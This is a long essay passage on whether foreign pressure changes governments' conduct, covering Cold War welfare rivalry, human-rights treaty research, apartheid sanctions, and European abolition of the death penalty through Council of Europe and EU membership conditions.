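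Spending in each bloc tended to follow spending in the other, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the study's six main models. However, it was strong only in the 1970s and absent in the 1960s. When the study examined the Western countries separately, it found no clear effect over the whole period, though it found one in the 1970s. Countries close to the other bloc did not respond more than distant ones, and a strong communist party at home made no difference. Both results are surprising if Western governments were afraid that their voters would prefer communism. The study checked that the oil crises of the 1970s did not produce the result, but an effect confined to one decade could still have come from something else that affected both blocs.

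Later research has not settled the question. Sant’Anna and Weller (2019), in *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, argue that communist revolutions and Soviet invasions abroad gave elites in rich countries a reason to keep inequality low. Such an effect should be easiest to find in divided Germany, where each state could see how the other treated its pensioners. But Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme?*, found that the rivalry mattered much more for pensions in East Germany than in West Germany. If so, communist governments were mainly the ones trying to keep up with their rivals on welfare.

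### Western prosperity and the end of communist rule

Communist leaders had more to fear from comparison because they could not justify their rule with free elections. About 3.6 million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Obinger and Schmitt describe how governments in the East turned to social policy in the 1970s, when they could no longer hope to overtake the West economically. After unrest in Poland, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged the Polish government to win support by modernising its benefits. Many historians think the cost of competing in both welfare and weapons helped ruin these economies.

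Some members of the Soviet elite changed their minds after seeing the West. Alexander Yakovlev, who became one of the main architects of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's president, visited a supermarket in Texas in September 1989 and wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people. Such memoirs are weak evidence of what caused a political decision, because the people who wrote them had good reasons to describe themselves as converts.

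Seeing a richer society does not necessarily turn ordinary people against their own. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not, because of the terrain. In a study published in 2009, the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference and found that Western television made young East Germans more satisfied with their government, probably because it entertained them. People around Dresden were also more likely to apply to leave East Germany.

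Western prosperity also cannot explain why communist rule collapsed in 1989 and not earlier. The West was already richer in 1956 and 1968, when Soviet troops crushed reform in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. By 1989 Gorbachev was unwilling to use force to save allied governments, the price of Soviet oil had fallen sharply, and Poland and Hungary owed large debts to Western lenders. Poland also had an organised opposition, the trade union Solidarity, which won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest that June. Its success encouraged people in neighbouring countries, so the most important example in the last few months came from inside the bloc.

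China's leaders also knew that the West was prosperous, and they had begun to copy its markets in 1978. But in June 1989 they sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing and kept one-party rule. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian governments would last longer if there were no freer countries to compare them with. The Soviet case gives this some support, because the comparison weakened Soviet leaders' confidence and gave them a reason to experiment. Whether people became freer depended on what their rulers learned from the comparison and whether those rulers were willing to shoot protesters.

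### Which reforms outlasted the rivalry?

In Norway, whether a reform lasted depended largely on whether it had become law before the fear of revolution faded in the early 1920s. The eight-hour day and proportional representation survived. A commission on public ownership of industry lost its funding in 1923, and parliament agreed in principle on an old-age pension that year but did not put one into effect until 1936. The difference in legal working hours between countries with and without Comintern invitations shrank from twelve hours in 1919 to between three and five in 1989. Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute the remaining difference mainly to the communist parties that formed after 1919, which kept up the pressure at home. On this account, the concessions lasted mainly because of continued pressure, not because elites had come to agree with them.

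American civil rights laws lasted for a similar reason. The United States tortured foreign prisoners in the years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but it did not bring back legal segregation. By 1991, millions of black Southerners could vote, and politicians who wanted to restore segregation would have had to face these voters in elections. Japan's ban on judicial torture gave the people it protected no such power. The ban remained law after the foreign courts closed in 1899, but in the 1930s the police tortured communists and other political suspects.

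## Do human-rights treaties and foreign pressure change how governments behave?

Since the Second World War, governments have made many promises like Japan's ban on judicial torture, usually to one another in treaties. Between 1965 and 1989 the United Nations adopted six main human-rights treaties, on civil and political rights, economic and social rights, children's rights, torture, racial discrimination, and discrimination against women. A government that ratifies one of these treaties accepts it as legally binding, but the committees that monitor the treaties cannot punish violations.

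Other governments have little reason to punish a government that breaks a human-rights treaty. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, points out that a country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate, but a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm any other state. Guatemala had ratified all six core human-rights treaties by 1992, but according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

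### The boomerang and the spiral

Pressure on an abusive government often starts with its own citizens. Keck and Sikkink, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), call the usual route a boomerang. A local group asks its government to stop an abuse, and the government ignores the group or punishes it. The group then sends evidence to organisations abroad, which persuade their own governments or an international body to pressure the group's government.

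Argentina is one of their main cases. The armed forces seized power in March 1976 and secretly abducted and killed thousands of people they considered subversive. The courts turned away relatives who asked where the victims were. Relatives and lawyers passed victims' names to Amnesty International, a human-rights organisation in London, which sent a mission that November and published its findings in 1977. President Carter's administration cut military aid to Argentina. In 1978 it held up export credit for American turbines until the junta agreed to invite the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional monitoring body. Abductions fell sharply that year.

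In 1999 Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink extended the boomerang pattern into a five-phase sequence they called the spiral model.

| Phase | What happens | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | The government abuses people, and groups abroad start to collect evidence | 1976: relatives pass names to Amnesty |
| Denial | The government rejects criticism as interference | 1977–78: the junta complains of an "anti-Argentine campaign" |
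| Tactical concessions | The government makes small changes to relieve the pressure | 1978–79: the junta invites the Inter-American Commission |
| Prescriptive status | The government accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties and changes laws | 1984–86: an elected government ratifies treaties and tries the junta's leaders |
| Rule-consistent behaviour | Officials follow the norm as a matter of habit | From 2005: trials resume after the Supreme Court strikes down amnesty laws |

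The outcome depends heavily on the third phase, in which the government makes concessions. It expects them to end the matter, but they give its opponents more room to act. When the Commission visited Argentina in 1979, for example, it received more than 5,000 complaints. A government that disputes the facts of each case is also no longer denying that the norm applies to it. The model also allows for a worse outcome, in which the government responds to a stronger opposition with more violence.

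Foreign pressure is only one possible explanation for the changes in Argentina. By 1978 the armed forces had killed or driven out most of the people they were hunting, so abductions might have fallen anyway. The junta gave up power in 1983 after losing the Falklands War to Britain. Great-power rivalry also gave it a way to escape pressure. When the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina supplied the grain, and Soviet diplomats helped protect the junta from criticism at the United Nations.

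Not all campaigns start with local victims. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international organisations that met resistance abroad and only then started a campaign with local partners. Many governments also stop at the fourth phase. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revised their model to explain the gap between accepting a norm and complying with it, and extended it to great powers, companies and rebel groups.

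### What happens after a country ratifies

Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament. She estimated how a country's rating changed with the number of years since it had ratified the relevant treaty. She controlled for the previous year's rating, income, war, democracy and, in most versions of the model, lasting differences between countries.

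None of the worldwide treaties was associated with better ratings across countries as a whole. Countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention had worse ratings than expected, but only when the model accounted for lasting differences between countries. Those that had ratified the Convention against Torture also had worse ratings than expected, but only when the model left those differences out, so neither result is firm. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on genocide, women's seats in the legislature and one test of civil liberties, but worse on torture. Hathaway suggests that ratifying a treaty is also a way to announce a position. If nobody checks whether a government complies, it can take credit for ratifying and use that to resist pressure for harder changes.

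Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, rating each government's use of killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-point scale. Countries that had ratified more of the six human-rights treaties in the study were slightly more repressive than expected, while countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. They call this a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify treaties for show but campaigners can then hold them to those treaties.

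The evidence that international organisations improve human rights is stronger than the evidence that treaties worsen them. With a separate baseline for each year, the estimated harm from treaties halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimated benefit of organisations remained. However, the measure counts citizens' memberships in international organisations of every kind, and a government that lets its citizens join hundreds of them may be less repressive to begin with.

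All these studies face a selection problem, because governments choose whether to ratify. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries are about to stop torturing prisoners whatever happens, and that 40 of these ratify a treaty, along with 10 of the other 50. Torture will then stop in 80 per cent of the countries that ratified and 20 per cent of those that did not, even if the treaty has no effect. Argentina, for example, ratified its treaties after the abductions had stopped. Studies can also understate a treaty's effect, if governments under criticism ratify to deflect it. Controlling for income or democracy does not remove the problem, because researchers cannot observe what a government intends.

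Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), tried to correct for selection by first predicting ratification from factors that should not affect abuse directly, such as a British legal tradition and how hard it is for a country to ratify a treaty. She found that ratification led to better practices on average, including on torture and women's rights. In her account, a treaty works through people inside the country. It puts an issue on the agenda, gives lawyers a text to use in court and makes campaigners more confident of success. She therefore argues that treaties help most in countries between dictatorship and settled democracy, where people have rights to gain and some freedom to organise. Such countries often improve for other reasons, and a legal tradition may itself affect how police treat prisoners, so her correction is probably incomplete.

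Trade agreements can supply the penalties that human-rights treaties lack. In a study of 177 countries from 1972 to 2002, Hafner-Burton found that repression often fell when an agreement made trade benefits depend on respect for human rights. Agreements that mentioned human rights without attaching benefits to them had no consistent effect. Making benefits depend on a government's conduct is called conditionality, and the European Union applies it most strongly to countries that want to join.

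The effects of foreign pressure may not last. In 2004 Togo's government made 22 commitments to the European Union to recover aid it had lost in 1993, and it released several hundred prisoners. The following year security forces and militias killed hundreds of people around a disputed election.

### Have monitors become stricter?

Most of these ratings come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The average rating has hardly changed since the 1970s. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that practices improved while the monitors became stricter, looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse. The torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. Coders who used such reports rated torture there as frequent in 1981, less frequent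 in 1991 and frequent again in 2001, but the rise after 1991 might reflect only the extra information.

If Fariss is right, the earlier studies of treaties are biased. Over time, more countries ratify and standards tighten, so ratification will seem to make countries behave worse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked for this in a sample of 15 countries by comparing State Department reports from three years before each country ratified the torture convention, the year it ratified and three years afterwards. They found no systematic increase in coverage. Their check could detect a jump at ratification, but it was less suited to detecting a slow change in every country.

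Fariss treats a country's respect for its people's physical safety as a hidden quantity that each data source measures imperfectly. For a given source, the chance that a country receives the worst rating in year t is:

P(worst rating) = F(α(t) − βθ)

Here θ is the country's true level of respect for human rights, β is how closely the source's ratings follow it, and α(t) is how strict the source is that year. F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If β is 1 and θ is 0, a rise in α from −1 to 1 raises the chance of the worst rating from 27 to 73 per cent, though the country has not changed. To keep the chance at 27 per cent, the country would have to raise θ to 2. Earlier models held α constant, so they would count the stricter rating as worse behaviour.

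The model needs a fixed point to separate stricter monitoring from worse government abuse. Fariss held strictness constant for five data sets on mass killings and political executions, which researchers revise as new evidence appears, and let it vary for eight measures taken from human-rights reports. The resulting scores show clear improvement from 1949 to 2010. When he used them to re-estimate the effect of ratifying the torture convention, the estimate changed from negative to positive. The two estimates were statistically distinct, but the positive one was only marginally distinguishable from zero. Fariss also said the comparison was not designed to show cause and effect.

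In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replied that the trend came almost entirely from the data on mass killing. They replaced all the figures on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model produced the same improvement. When they gave every measure a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) answered that Cingranelli and Filippov had confused how scholars code the reports with how monitors write them, and he defended his result with simulations.

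Later work supports Fariss on this point. Arnon, Haschke and Park (*The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, 2023) found substantial bias in the scores and traced it to the reports, not the coders. But stricter reports do not prove that torture has declined, and Cingranelli and Filippov's test suggests that the evidence of improvement mainly concerns mass killing. Fariss has still given a good reason to doubt that treaties make governments behave worse.

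### Shaming and backlash

Most foreign pressure is public criticism, which political scientists call naming and shaming. In Public Seminar, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and works better, but that allies are reluctant to offer it. Rivals criticise one another readily and often provoke defiance. The Cold War partly fits this pattern, because American officials worried about Soviet propaganda largely for its effect on friendly and neutral countries.

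A government may gain from criticising a rival even if the rival does not change its behaviour. In a survey experiment with Americans, *Champions and Pariahs* found that when one country criticised another's human-rights record, the target's image suffered and the critic's improved. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming*, argues that domestic political incentives also help explain why governments criticise others. If voters reward the criticism itself, a government has less reason to follow it with measures that require sacrifice.

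*Race, shaming, and international human rights* (American Journal of Political Science, 2024) describes how governments respond to human-rights criticism by accusing their critics of racism, and so win back some of the support they have lost. In the survey it reports, almost 60 per cent of one group of respondents agreed that an Amnesty report accusing Israel of apartheid was antisemitic. Critics seemed less biased when they included an explicit anti-racist message.

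Activists who seek foreign pressure on their own government may face retaliation for it. Steinert and Smidt (2025), in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, studied groups that reported abuses to UN experts. These groups said that relations with their governments worsened after the UN took up their complaints. In India, media reports of repression against such groups also increased, and the pattern was not confined to dictatorships. The International Commission of Jurists' *Safeguarding Civil Society Space at the UN* (2026) finds that reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN are increasing while funding for their organisations declines. The United States, once a major source of pressure on other governments, has withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council.

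### Sanctions against apartheid

South Africa faced decades of shaming, boycotts and sanctions over apartheid, the system that from 1948 classified people by race, denied the black majority a vote and dictated where they could live. The International Olympic Committee kept the country out of the Games from 1964, and the UN Security Council imposed a compulsory arms embargo in 1977. The government responded by building its own arms industry and making oil from coal. The United States and Britain, which valued South Africa as an ally against communism, vetoed wider UN sanctions.

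The pressure increased after an uprising began in the black townships in 1984. When the government declared a state of emergency in July 1985, the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its short-term loans. Other banks followed, and South Africa suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. In October 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass a law banning many imports from South Africa and new investment there. The law listed conditions for ending the sanctions, including freeing Nelson Mandela, legalising opposition parties and opening negotiations. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and freed Mandela in February 1990, and South Africans of all races voted in 1994.

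Economists doubt that the sanctions did much damage by themselves. Philip Levy argued in 1999 that their economic effect was small, and gave more weight to black resistance, the inefficiency of apartheid and the collapse of Soviet communism. That year, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan reported that announcements of boycotts and withdrawals had little effect on South African financial markets. The debt crisis hurt more, but the banks were reacting to the uprising, so we cannot separate their pressure from that of black South Africans.

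White voters at first moved away from reform. In the whites-only election of 1987, a party that opposed even the government's limited changes became the official opposition. But in a 1992 referendum, about 69 per cent of white voters supported negotiations, after de Klerk warned that a "no" would bring back isolation. By then sanctions were ending and South African teams were playing abroad again, so voters risked losing these gains if they voted "no".

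During the Cold War, the Soviet Union armed the ANC, while the West protected the South African government that the ANC was fighting. When the Cold War ended, the government had less to fear from an ANC without Soviet support, and the West had less reason to protect apartheid. Reform came when a rivalry had eased, as it had when Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. South Africa ratified the UN treaties on civil and political rights and on torture only in 1998, so those treaties cannot explain the end of apartheid.

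### What leaders can change quickly

Governments that attract criticism are usually abusive already, which makes it hard to tell what the criticism does. A lottery offers better evidence. Every few years, each UN member must answer questions from other governments about its record, in a procedure called Universal Periodic Review. In 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order of the reviews. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, compared countries in the years when they were under review with countries that were not:

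| What governments did | Not under review (% of country-years) | Under review (% of country-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Granted amnesties to opponents | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Began trials of their own officials for abuses | 13.5 | 18.2 |
| Set up truth commissions | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Reviews had no clear effect in either direction on torture or political killing, and the other changes did not last beyond the year of review. The amnesty result is the most secure. The results for trials and truth commissions weaken in a stricter test that accounts for 56 countries whose review years depended on their terms on the Council rather than the draw. Only one country set up a truth commission while under review.

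Schmidt attributes the pattern to what leaders can do at short notice. A president can free prisoners or order a prosecution in time for a meeting in Geneva. Israel announced at its review in October 2013 that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. A truth commission, by contrast, might uncover more abuses for foreigners to criticise. The conduct of thousands of police officers and guards changes slowly even when a leader wants to change it.

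Foreign pressure works best when it offers something the government wants in return for a specific act that outsiders can verify, such as freeing Mandela. When governments can satisfy their critics with a signature or a speech, pressure is more likely to change only what they say. Torture in police cells is especially hard to stop from abroad, because foreign governments rarely see it and leaders can deny that they ordered it. Local lawyers and victims' relatives are more likely to find out about it, and Simmons's results suggest that a treaty helps them if they can take the case to a court that the government obeys.

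## How did Europe come to abolish the death penalty almost everywhere?

Most of Western Europe had given up the death penalty before any institution demanded it. From 1994, European institutions made ending executions a condition of membership. They took advantage of the fact that foreign governments can find out whether a country's law allows executions far more easily than whether its police torture prisoners. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) records no executions anywhere in Europe or Central Asia in 2025.

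### Western Europe acted first

Small countries abolished the death penalty first. Norway did so for civil crimes in 1902, long before West Germany (1949), Britain (1969) and France (1981). In *Public Opinion and the Abolition or Retention of the Death Penalty*, Beale (2014) compared the three larger countries with Canada and the United States and found that politicians usually acted against the wishes of most voters.

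| Country | Decision | Public support for the death penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | New constitution bans it, 1949 | 77% | Still banned |
| Britain | Parliament suspends it for murder, 1965 | 60–70% | Parliament makes the ban permanent in 1969 |
| Canada | Parliament abolishes it for ordinary crimes by 130 votes to 124, 1976 | Over 70% | An attempt to restore it fails in 1987 |
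| United States | Supreme Court strikes down existing laws, 1972 | About 50% | 35 states pass new laws within four years |

Support was lowest in the United States, the only country in the table that brought the death penalty back. Beale's explanation is that European and Canadian politicians had more protection from voters. They served longer terms, their parties chose the candidates, and a national parliament decided criminal law. American politicians face frequent elections and can lose their party's nomination to a challenger, and each state writes most of its own criminal law.

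European politicians also used procedure to protect themselves. The British government left the bill to an ordinary member of Parliament and let members vote as they wished, but quietly made time for the debate. It then brought the final vote forward by a year to keep it away from the next election.

In Beale's account, research that found no deterrent effect persuaded many of these politicians, as did cases in which Britain had probably hanged innocent men. In Germany, the Nazis' use of executions was another argument for abolition. Hans-Christoph Seebohm, an industrialist who had collaborated with the Nazis, first proposed the German ban because he wanted to save war criminals from the Allies' executioners. Historians disagree about how much his proposal mattered.

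The example of other countries probably mattered more in France, which acted last. Robert Badinter, the justice minister, told parliament in 1981 that France was almost the only country in Western Europe that still had the death penalty. This was an appeal to emulation, since no foreign government was threatening France or offering it anything. But Badinter himself had opposed executions on principle for years.

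### The protocols and the price of entry

Once the large Western countries agreed, they wrote abolition into treaties. In 1983 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted Protocol 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights. It abolishes the death penalty but lets states keep it for crimes committed in war or under imminent threat of war. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked for a treaty without this exception in its recommendation *Abolition of capital punishment* (1994). The Assembly argued that wartime courts act quickly and with few safeguards, and so are especially likely to execute innocent people. Protocol 13, adopted in 2002, removed the exception.

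At first, states were free to ignore Protocol 6. That became harder after 1989, when former communist countries applied to join the Council. In 1994 eleven members and seven states with guest status still had death-penalty laws, and together they had executed 59 people the year before. In a resolution that year, also titled *Abolition of capital punishment*, the Assembly therefore called for making willingness to ratify Protocol 6 a condition of entry. By 1996, when it adopted *Abolition of the death penalty in Europe*, applicants also had to stop executions on the day they joined. The Assembly could refuse to seat the delegations of states that broke their promises.

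Applicants had to promise more than some existing members had done. The 1996 resolution lists eight members that no longer used the death penalty but still had it in their laws, including Britain, which kept it for treason and some military offences until 1998.

The EU added a larger reward, membership with access to its markets and subsidies. In 1993 its leaders declared that new members must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The EU came to treat abolition as part of this condition, so a country had to end the death penalty before it could join.

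### The external incentives model

In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, the political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) revisited the external incentives model, which they had developed to explain when such conditions work. In this model, membership is a bargain in which a government weighs the reward against what it would lose by complying. If it refuses, the EU simply withholds the reward.

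They state the model in words, but a short formula shows how its main parts fit together. A government complies when

(p − q) × R × d > C

Here R is the value of the reward, and C is how much reform would hurt the government politically at home. The government has a chance p of getting the reward if it complies and a chance q if it doesn't. The factor d is between 0 and 1, and is smaller the later the reward would come. Suppose R is 20 and C is 5.

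| Situation | p | q | d | Expected gain | Does the government reform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise, firm threat, early date | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14.4 | Yes |
| The same, but a distant date | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 | No |
| Doubtful promise | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | No |
| Empty threat | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 | No |

A government must therefore believe both that it will get in if it reforms and that it will be kept out if it doesn't. Strengthening one belief can weaken the other. An organisation that hardly needs a new member can easily threaten to keep it out, but for the same reason the applicant may doubt that it will ever get in. The threat becomes less credible as negotiations advance, because the organisation has invested time and money in the applicant.

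Governments are also more likely to meet a condition when it is clear, since they delay or do the wrong thing when they don't know exactly what they must do. Abolishing the death penalty is an unusually clear condition. A condition can also fail if another power offers similar benefits and demands less in return.

The cost C depends on domestic politics. It is high if a government expects to lose votes or coalition partners over the reform, or if the reform would hurt people who can block it. It can be negative if the government wanted the reform anyway.

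Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found strong support for the model in the countries that joined the EU from 2004. Outside influence was patchy before the EU offered membership, and afterwards its success depended mainly on how credible the offer was. Their research covered democratic standards and many kinds of EU rules, so whether their findings fit the death penalty depends on the individual cases.

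### Ukraine and Russia: membership before abolition

Ukraine joined the Council of Europe on 9 November 1995, having promised to stop executions from that day, but it executed 89 people in the first half of 1996. The Council's Assembly reported this figure in *Honouring of the commitment entered into by Ukraine upon accession* (1997), and complained that the authorities apparently did not tell even the prisoners' families about the executions and buried the dead in unmarked graves. According to the Kyiv Post's *Council of Europe gets strict with Ukraine*, the country executed 212 people between joining and March 1997.

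In the model's terms, the Council had given the reward too early. It could now only threaten to exclude Ukraine's delegation, and it made that threat on 29 January 1997. Executions continued until at least 11 March and then stopped. A year later, the Assembly condemned Ukraine again in *Executions in Ukraine* (1998), because the country had executed at least thirteen people in 1997 and had no legal moratorium. But RFE/RL's *Ukraine* (1998) reports that on the same day the Assembly voted to seat the Ukrainian delegation, against the advice of its legal committee.

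After the executions stopped, Ukrainian courts kept passing death sentences, 146 of them in one year. The Assembly renewed its threat in 1999. That December Ukraine's Constitutional Court ruled that the death penalty violated the constitution, and in 2000 parliament removed it from the criminal code and ratified Protocol 6. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, a Ukrainian organisation, credits the Council's pressure with ending the executions. The timing supports this, since they stopped within weeks of the first explicit threat. The pressure took almost three more years to produce abolition, which came through the court ruling after parliament had avoided the decision.

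Russia made much the same promises when it joined in February 1996. Its officials admitted to at least 86 executions in 1995 and 53 in 1996, before a moratorium in August. Renate Wohlwend, who reported on the subject for the Assembly, told RFE/RL that the true figures were probably in the hundreds. Russia signed Protocol 6 in April 1997, but the Duma, the lower house of parliament, was strongly opposed and never ratified it. The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that the Council might have to expel Russia if the Duma kept refusing to ratify. The Council never expelled Russia over the death penalty, and the threat was not very credible, because Russia was a nuclear power that the Council badly wanted as a member.

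In Russia, the Constitutional Court stopped death sentences when the Duma would not. In 1999 it barred them until every region had jury trials. When that condition was about to be met in 2009, the court extended the ban, partly because Russia had signed Protocol 6.

### Turkey and Belarus: near and far from membership

Turkey had been in the Council of Europe since 1949 and had executed nobody since 1984, but it abolished the death penalty only when EU membership seemed within reach. In June 1999 a court sentenced Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish armed movement, to death. Many Turks wanted him hanged, so sparing him was politically risky. That December the EU accepted Turkey as a candidate, and the government put off the execution. Parliament abolished the death penalty in peacetime in August 2002 and for all crimes in 2004, and membership talks opened in 2005. Since Turkey had resisted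 the Council's example for decades, the prospect of EU membership is the best explanation for the timing of abolition.

Belarus, the last country in Europe that still executes people, never had such a prospect. In 1996 Alexander Lukashenko, its president since 1994, held a referendum in which about 80 per cent of voters, on the official count, chose to keep the death penalty. The Council suspended the country's guest status soon afterwards because Lukashenko had seized wider powers. Abolition alone would not have restored that status, and Russia offered cheap energy and loans without asking for reform.

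In 2025, for the first time since Lukashenko took office, Amnesty International recorded no death sentences or executions in Belarus. It could not confirm how many people were still on death row, because the authorities carry out executions in secret and did not answer its questions. It also did not know what had happened to two men who lost their final appeals in 2020 and 2024. Given these gaps, one year without recorded cases doesn't show that Belarus has stopped using the death penalty.

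### Pressure, example and conviction

Andrew Hammel, a legal scholar who once represented death row prisoners in Texas, writes that national elites in Western Europe ignored public opinion and ended executions because they had come to see them as a human rights violation. In Eastern Europe, he writes, European institutions imposed abolition. Beale's account of the West agrees with Hammel's but relies heavily on his book, so the two are not independent.

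Romania, Czechoslovakia and Hungary all abolished the death penalty in 1990, about four years before the Assembly asked for abolition as a condition of entry. Romania acted first, in January, days after soldiers shot its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The three countries' new leaders associated executions with communist rule and wanted their countries to resemble Western Europe, so conviction and emulation explain these cases better than conditionality does. Conditionality matters most for countries that were still executing people when they joined, such as Ukraine and Russia, and for those that abolished the death penalty to keep a promise. Armenia's parliament, for example, voted 92 to 1 for abolition after the country joined, according to A1+, an Armenian news outlet.

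The former Soviet republics of Central Asia show that a country could also abolish the death penalty without democracy or any prospect of joining the Council of Europe or the EU. Turkmenistan did so in 1999 under a dictator, and Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had followed by 2021. Their governments may have wanted a better reputation abroad, and a ruler who can imprison opponents for life gives up little by abolishing the death penalty.

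*Death Penalty* (2008), a statistical study covering 1950 to 2002, found that countries were more likely to abolish the death penalty if they were democracies, had recently moved towards democracy, faced outside political pressure or had neighbours that had abolished it. These influences reached Eastern Europe at almost the same time after 1989, so it is hard to say how much each contributed there. Ukraine in early 1997 is a more informative case because executions stopped soon after a specific threat, with no change of government.

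Public opinion usually turned against the death penalty only after abolition. In France, support fell by about 20 per cent in the 25 years after abolition. In Germany, it fell by more than half in fifty years. By 2012, support across Western Europe was between 15 and 30 per cent, according to Hammel, though majorities in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still favoured executions. Beale cites a study of 17 nations which found that, after allowing for other differences, people in countries with the death penalty were almost three times as likely to support it as people in countries without it. Abolition may not have caused all of that gap, since countries with less support could also find it easier to abolish the death penalty.

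Hammel's explanation is that people lose interest. Either crime doesn't rise as feared or experts blame the rise on something else, and the subject stops winning votes. Eventually only fringe parties call for executions, which makes other politicians reluctant to join them. The Assembly claimed in *Resolution 1807* (2011) that leaders who abolished the penalty had suffered no public backlash. As an interested party, it had reason to exaggerate, but abolition did last in Britain, France and Germany. Foreign pressure can therefore produce a lasting reform even when most people oppose it at first, provided the pressure continues long enough for them to get used to the change.

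### What happened when the reward faded

The external incentives model predicts that countries will comply less once they have joined, because the EU can no longer withhold membership. Its strongest sanction for a breach of democratic values is to suspend some of a member's rights, and every other member government must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that, as predicted, the EU's weak threats failed to stop some new members from undermining democratic institutions. On single market rules, which a court can enforce with fines, most new members complied better than the old ones, which the model had not predicted.

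Abolition has also lasted better than the model would suggest. No member of the Council of Europe has restored the death penalty since the Assembly adopted its entry rule in 1994, although several leaders have raised the idea:

- In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said in April 2015 that the question should stay on the agenda. EU officials objected, and within days he assured the president of the European Parliament that he had no plans to bring it back.
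- In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan promised after the failed coup of July 2016 to sign a restoration law if parliament passed one. EU leaders replied that this would end the membership talks. The talks stalled anyway by 2018, but parliament never passed the law.
- In Russia, the former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested in February 2022 that the country could now restore the penalty, after the Council suspended it over the invasion of Ukraine.

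Orbán's retreat fits the model, because a law allowing executions is a breach he could hardly have disguised. But a government that wants to control its judges can do so in small steps and dispute what each one means.

Russia is a harder test because it had no European reward left to lose after the Council expelled it on 16 March 2022 and the European Convention ceased to apply there six months later. In June 2022, courts run by its allies in occupied Donetsk sentenced three foreign fighters to death, though all three were freed in a prisoner exchange that September. In Russia itself, the moratorium has survived, and Amnesty International recorded no death sentences or executions there in 2025. The Constitutional Court's rulings still stand, but a government that controls its courts could probably get round them. The government may have held back more because it has no pressing need for executions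 than because values have changed, and it could come to need them.

Ukraine has kept its ban on the death penalty during the war with Russia. In 2003 it ratified Protocol 13, which allows no exception for wartime. Since 2022 it has also been a candidate for EU membership, which again gives it a large incentive to keep the ban.

Treaties also helped prevent countries outside the Council of Europe from restoring the death penalty. After a man abducted, raped and killed a 17-year-old girl in Kyrgyzstan in September 2025, President Sadyr Japarov proposed bringing back the death penalty for crimes against women and children. In December, the Constitutional Court ruled that he could not even put the proposal to a referendum, partly because in 2010 Kyrgyzstan had joined a UN treaty against the death penalty that has no provision for withdrawal. The UN's own committees could not have enforced the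 treaty.

### European drugs and American executions

European governments also tried to influence the United States, to which they could not offer membership. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send Jens Soering, a German wanted for murder, to face years on death row in Virginia. Britain extradited him only after Virginia agreed not to seek his execution. European countries have since routinely demanded such assurances, which protect the person they hand over but do not change American law.

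Trade also let Europe influence executions elsewhere. American states used an anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, in lethal injections. Its only American manufacturer planned to produce it in Italy, but Italy demanded a guarantee that none would reach executioners, and the company stopped making the drug in January 2011. In December 2011 the EU required exporters of this and similar drugs to obtain a licence, which officials must refuse if the buyer is likely to use the drugs to execute prisoners.

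The states looked for substitutes. Some bought drugs from small pharmacies and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. Others tried new drugs or revived old methods. In January 2024, Alabama became the first state to kill a prisoner with nitrogen gas, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

American executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, before the EU's drug controls began, and to 11 in 2021. But there were 47 in 2025, the most since 2009, almost half of them in Florida. The shortage of drugs delayed many executions and probably prevented some, but it did not change the minds of states that wanted to carry them out. It made executions harder without offering states anything in return for abolition, and American voters give little weight to foreign opinion.

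### More abolitionist countries, more executions

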